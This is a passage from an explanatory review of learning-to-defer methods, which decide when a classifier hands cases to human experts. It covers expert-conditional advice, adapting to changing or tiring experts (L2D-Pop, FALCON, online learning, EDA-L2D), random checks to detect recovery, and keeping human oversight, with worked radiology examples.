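An expert's accuracy thus depends on the information that comes with a case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* makes that information part of the decision. For each case, the system chooses an expert j and a source of advice k, where k = 0 means no advice, before it sees what the advice contains. Write α_jk(x) for the expert's accuracy with that source. When the task is to give the right label, the best choice minimises

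$$1-\alpha_{jk}(x)+\text{fee}_j+\text{fee}_k$$

Advice, such as a patient's history, can change which expert is best. In an invented example, the radiologist is right on 90% of certain scans without the history and 92% with it, while a colleague is right on 86% without it and 95% with it. A system trained on readings made without histories would choose the radiologist. If both doctors have the histories in daily work, that choice lowers accuracy on these scans by three percentage points, and training on more readings made without histories would not fix it.

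The bound on the loss from a wrong choice again depends on only two estimation errors, those for the chosen pair of expert and source and for the best pair. The fees add nothing to the bound because they are known exactly. But there are more accuracies to estimate, 15 for three experts and four sources, counting the option of no advice. Buying advice from every source for every training case may also be too expensive.

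The paper's remedy uses one reference expert's unaided answers, which are on record for every case. It estimates how often a pair errs when the reference expert is right and when the reference expert is wrong, then averages the two rates, weighted by how often each happens. If a pair errs on 10% of the cases the reference expert gets right and 60% of the others, and the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the pair's error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. In a simulation where developers obtained the advice for a quarter of the cases, this reduced the variance of the estimate by 47.5% compared with averaging those cases alone. The gain disappears if the pair errs equally often whether the reference expert is right or wrong.

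The paper also proves that a training shortcut can lead the system to pick the wrong expert. The shortcut multiplies one loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of advice, so an expensive source of advice can count against an expert even if the system would never buy it for them.

In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, the new method had the lowest average total of errors and advice fees at every fee level. The margins were small. At one fee level in the fact-checking test, for example, the new method averaged 0.576 and the standard joint loss averaged 0.584. All the experts were trained models, including language models that received extra passages of text.

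The four messages in the wildlife study would fit this framework as free sources of advice, and a system with good estimates would usually tell people only that it had deferred the case. But someone would first have to record people's answers under each message. The framework also assumes that an expert always responds the same way to the same case and advice, so it can't account for fatigue or the effect of seeing too many similar cases.

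## Tracking an expert who changes

When an expert's accuracy varies over time, the Bayes rule must use the accuracy at the current time t, α_t(x), instead of a fixed α(x). Mou and colleagues point out that tracking α_t(x) helps only if it crosses the classifier's accuracy. For example, if the classifier is right on 70% of unclear scans and a radiologist's accuracy on them varies between 75% and 95%, the radiologist should read them all. If the radiologist's accuracy sometimes drops to 60%, the classifier should handle these scans until the radiologist's accuracy is back above 70%.

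Four methods use different information to adapt to the expert. L2D-Pop, by Tailor and colleagues, uses a small set of answers from the expert on duty. FALCON (*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*) counts the cases the expert has already handled. The method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the deferral rule after every decision. EDA-L2D, by Mou and colleagues, combines how the expert's accuracy changes over time with a record of past answers.

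| Method | Information about the expert during use | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| L2D-Pop | A few dozen of that person's answers | New experts resemble those in the training data |
| FALCON | Number of cases handled so far | Accuracy follows a known type of fatigue curve |
| Online learning to defer | Whether each chosen answer was right | One linear rule suits the whole period of use |
| EDA-L2D | Position in the session and the last checked answer | Accuracy varies over time much as it did in training |

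### A few answers from a new expert

L2D-Pop trains on answers from many experts. Its deferral rule uses the case and a description of the expert on duty. The description comes from a context set, a small number of cases with known labels that this expert has answered. A doctor could produce this set by reading some old scans before a shift.

Tailor and colleagues tried two ways of using the context set. The first, fine-tuning, takes a system trained on the average expert and trains it for a few more steps on the new person's answers. The second, a neural process, turns each answered case into a list of numbers and averages the lists to describe the person. It needs no further training when someone new arrives. A refined version gives more weight to answered cases that resemble the current case, so if a scan shows a possible fracture, the doctor's earlier fracture readings count most.

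A few answers can be enough to judge a new expert because the system has already learned how experts differ. Suppose half of a region's radiologists are right on 90% of unclear scans and the other half on 60%. A new radiologist reads ten such scans and gets nine right. That result alone is compatible with any accuracy from 60% to 98%. But a radiologist from the more accurate half is 9.6 times as likely to get nine right as one from the other half, so there is a 91% chance that the newcomer belongs to the more accurate half. The inference fails if the newcomer trained elsewhere and fits neither group.

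The tests used context sets of 50 answers for photographs and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. The system trained with ten simulated experts, five of whom were replaced with new ones for testing. When the experts had very different strengths, the neural process improved the team's performance more than fine-tuning did.

Without a context set, the neural process kept nearly 99% of cases for the classifier. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe because the system has no information about the expert, but it is safe only if the classifier does well alone. They also suggest a better fallback, a second system trained on the average expert.

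L2D-Pop cannot detect whether a person has changed since giving the answers in the context set. Answers collected at eight in the morning don't reflect fatigue at noon. Tailor and colleagues recommend using recent answers, and leave experts who change after training to future work. A hospital could collect a new set every day, but the 50 extra readings would add a sixth to the 300 unclear scans that the radiologist already reads.

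### Planning around fatigue

FALCON assumes that the expert warms up and then tires. If u is the number of cases the expert has handled in the session, accuracy is

$$\alpha(u)=\begin{cases}\alpha_0+(\alpha_{\text{peak}}-\alpha_0)\left(\dfrac{u}{u_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2 & u\le u_{\text{peak}}\\[2ex] \alpha_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{\alpha_{\text{peak}}-\alpha_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\kappa(u-u_{\text{mid}})}} & u>u_{\text{peak}}\end{cases}$$

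Accuracy starts at α_0, peaks after u_peak cases and then falls towards α_base. The decline is half complete at u_mid, and κ sets how steep it is. One of the paper's examples has an initial accuracy of 90%, a peak of 100%, a floor of 70% and κ = 0.1. In a session of 200 cases, this expert's accuracy would peak after 10 cases, then fall to 98% after 50, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

Each deferred case raises u by one, and a case the classifier keeps leaves it unchanged. The expert starts each session fresh but doesn't recover during it, so the system has to plan ahead.

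Suppose 200 scans arrive in two batches of 100. The classifier is right on 90% of the first batch and 60% of the second. The radiologist is right on 95% of the first 100 scans they read that day and 65% of later scans. A rule that considers one scan at a time defers both batches, because the radiologist is five points better on each, and the team gets 95 + 65 = 160 right. If the classifier handles the first batch and the radiologist reads only the second, the team gets 90 + 95 = 185 right, with half as many expert readings.

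FALCON learns such plans by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error over many simulated sessions in which each correct answer earns a reward. Developers set lower and upper limits on the share of cases deferred, and during training a penalty grows for as long as the system is outside these limits. For example, they set the limits at 55% and 65% to leave about 40% of cases with the classifier.

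Averaged over all levels of coverage, FALCON's accuracy on four image datasets was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than that of the best of four other deferral methods. The table gives this average accuracy, in per cent, for three fatigue patterns on CIFAR-100. All the methods had trained on a broad range of curves and received no extra training on the pattern being tested.

| Expert's accuracy over the session | Best other method | FALCON |
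|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Rises, then declines gradually | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps | 67.5 | 71.7 |

FALCON should have some advantage over the other methods because they assume a constant expert. A further test suggests that planning matters. The researchers gave an ordinary deferral method the same kind of memory as FALCON but didn't train it to plan. With memory, the method did better than the original version when it deferred few cases and worse when it deferred many. FALCON beat both versions at every level of coverage.

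The fatigue curve is the weak point. The researchers checked it against a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale, in which film readers' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. FALCON still came first when a simulated expert followed that decline on images of colon tissue. But the much larger English screening study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such decline. FALCON receives only a count of cases, not whether the expert was right, so it can't detect that a particular reader isn't tiring and would take scans away from that reader anyway. It also treats every case as equally tiring, a simplification the researchers hope to remove.

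### Learning from each decision

The online method needs no earlier record of the experts' answers. For each case, it receives the input and a list of available experts. It gives a linear score to every label and every available expert, and usually chooses the one with the highest score. The only feedback it then receives is whether that choice was right. After a deferral to one radiologist, the feedback doesn't include what another would have answered. A wrong label also leaves the correct one unknown when there are several others.

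To learn about actions that currently score badly, the system sometimes chooses at random. In the main proof, the probability of a random choice at case t is the smaller of one half and t^(−1/3), which is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. This adds up to about 150 random choices in the first 1,000 cases and 3,200 in the first 100,000. Results from unlikely actions get extra weight, so the result of an action that the system had a 2% chance of taking counts 50 times.

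Dang and colleagues proved that the expected extra loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed linear rule, grows no faster than T^(2/3). With eight times as many cases, the bound on the total extra loss is four times as large, so the bound on the average extra loss per case halves.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The linear rule that is best over the whole period must also have the lowest training loss available on each separate case. The input may include the time, so one rule can treat the same scan differently in the morning and the afternoon, but only if a linear function can represent the change. The experts' accuracies may vary in any way as long as the system's random choices don't influence them. The proof therefore doesn't cover the kind of fatigue modeled in FALCON, where each deferral tires the expert.

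In one experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four topics with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert initially knew two topics and guessed on the others. During the run, each expert's knowledge moved to the other two topics, and the experts' availability changed. The experts the system chose remained highly accurate on the stories it sent them, and its loss stayed stable. The system chose randomly on about 6% of the stories, and its learning steps followed a different rule from the one in the proof.

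Random choices are harder to accept in a hospital, because the system chooses among labels as well as experts and would occasionally give a patient a random diagnosis. A hospital would want the system to explore only by deferring to experts, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

### A session's pattern and a record of past answers

EDA-L2D has two versions, and both minimize the joint softmax loss summed over the steps of a session. The simpler one has a separate deferral output for each step, such as 50 outputs for a session of 50 images, so its decision to defer can depend on how far the session has progressed. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier cases forward to the next one. At each step, this network receives the image and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. That result is updated at every step in training, but only after a deferral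 in use.

Mou and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, using their simulated experts modelled on three CIFAR-10H workers. One worker was nearly perfect for the first 120 or so of 200 images and then declined sharply. Another's accuracy fell briefly to about 15% and then recovered. The third improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The table gives the team's accuracy in per cent.

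| System | Sharp decline | Short lapse | Late decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 |
| Separate output for each step | 93.83 | 93.52 | 94.86 |
| Recurrent network | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 |
| Recurrent network, feedback withheld | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 |

Most of the gain comes from the learned time pattern. For the worker with the sharp decline, the recurrent network gained 3.32 points, and 2.96 of them remained without feedback. The other 0.36 points are uncertain, with a standard error of 0.21. For the other two workers, feedback added less than 0.05 points. The largest gain also depends on an unusual expert, since the worker with the sharp decline passed only six of the ten attention checks, too few to meet the standard that Peterson and colleagues set for CIFAR-10H.

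When Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' real answers instead of simulating them, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. This confirms that the method works when some images are harder than others. But the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the test can't show whether a worker would tire at the same point on another day.

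The chest X-ray test is further from practice. For each of 14 findings, the system gave either the model's probability or a simulated radiologist's yes-or-no answer. Tracking the radiologist's changes within each day raised the average AUC from 0.792 to 0.836. The pattern of changes came from Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021), who found that trainee radiologists' first reports became less similar to the final versions over the working day.

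Mou and colleagues doubled these swings and rescaled them to a realistic range of accuracy, 69.5% to 88.5%. These changes were too small to affect the deferral decision, so they amplified the swings within each day sixfold, producing accuracies between 50% and 100%, in what they call a stress test. The test shows that EDA-L2D can follow an expert whose accuracy varies widely. But the need to amplify the swings suggests that tracking might gain nothing on these images with radiologists who vary by a normal amount.

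Feedback helps more when the expert departs from the usual pattern. In one test, the expert's accuracy dropped by a further 15 points for five steps, and feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers, in the order of the table. This made up for only part of the loss. For the worker with the short lapse, the recurrent network's lead over the system that ignored time still shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74.

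Sessions longer than those in training were harder to handle. The researchers added ten steps in which the expert with the late decline was 10 points less accurate than at the end of the training pattern. The recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time, even though the network received feedback. The version with separate outputs reused its last output for the added steps and stayed 0.2 points ahead of the system that ignored time.

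A hospital whose radiologists perform worse at the same time every day could therefore start with the simpler version, or add the time of day to x. Feedback is more useful for lasting changes, because true labels arrive slowly. A biopsy result, for example, may take days, which is too late to help with a radiologist's bad morning. On CIFAR-10, delivering the results only every ten steps cut the contribution of feedback from 0.36 points to 0.15.

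### When the system stops deferring

If a radiologist's accuracy on unclear scans falls to 60%, the system should stop deferring those scans. But it gets feedback only on deferred cases, so it can't detect when the radiologist's accuracy returns to 90%. It then keeps reading all 300 unclear scans itself each day and gets 60 fewer right than the radiologist would.

Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring cases to gather feedback, which the online method does but EDA-L2D does not. Suppose the system sends the radiologist a few unclear scans each day, chosen at random, and resumes normal deferral when the radiologist gets at least 48 out of a block of 60 right. A radiologist who is right 60% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time has more than a 99% chance.

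While the radiologist is at 60%, each check loses 0.1 correct readings on average, because the classifier is ten points better. After the recovery, each unclear scan left to the classifier means an average loss of 0.2. The table compares three rates of checking for a radiologist who is at 60% for 30 days and then recovers, just as a new block begins. Losses are relative to a system that always knows the radiologist's accuracy.

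| Checks per day | Lost during the 30 days | Days to confirm recovery | Lost while confirming | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 4 | 228 | 273 |
| 30 | 90 | 2 | 108 | 198 |
| 60 | 180 | 1 | 48 | 228 |

Thirty checks a day is the best of these rates. The system gains 60 correct readings a day once it resumes deferral, which offsets the readings lost to the checks within four days. The best rate depends on how long the bad period lasts. If it lasted 300 days, about 11 checks a day would be enough.

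A hospital can make the checks safer by using the classifier's answer for the patient and recording the radiologist's answer only as a measurement. The checks then take the radiologist's time but don't reduce accuracy during the bad period. The hospital could also use old scans with known diagnoses, as in a context set for L2D-Pop. It then wouldn't have to wait for true labels, but a radiologist may read archived scans differently from current patients' scans.

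### Handing more decisions to the model

When the system gives an expert a low rating, it hands more decisions to the model. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight if the model makes mistakes, and say that experts should still be able to override it.

Suppose the system has rated the radiologist at 60% and keeps all 300 unclear scans. A new scanner then lowers the classifier's accuracy on them from 70% to 50%. The radiologist is now the better reader, but the system still rates the classifier at 70% and keeps the scans. The classifier makes 150 errors a day on scans that no radiologist sees. Randomly checking 30 scans a day would help here too. After two days the hospital would have 60 checked scans, and once the true labels arrived, it would find that the classifier had got about 30 right instead of the expected 42.

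Radiologists can override the model only on scans they see, so the hospital has to show them the cases the model keeps as well as those it defers. Even then, an override doesn't always help. Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of unclear scans, there are two possible answers, and the classifier and radiologist make independent errors. If the radiologist is right on 60% of these scans, as the system rates them, the classifier is right in 61% of their disagreements. If the rating is wrong and the radiologist is right on 90%, the radiologist is right in 79% of the disagreements. Whether an override is likely to help therefore depends on the radiologist's accuracy, which the system may have misjudged. A second radiologist could settle the disagreements without relying on the rating.

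Overrides also produce expert answers on cases the system kept, but the radiologist chooses which cases to override, so their accuracy on those cases isn't an estimate of α(x). The random checks are still necessary. A lower limit on deferral, like the one in FALCON, would also stop the expert's share of the work from falling to zero, although FALCON enforces its limit only on average during training.

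Tracking requires a record of when each expert was right and wrong. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only to decide who handles each case. Otherwise, a radiologist who disagrees with the model may hesitate to override it, because a mistaken override would count against them.
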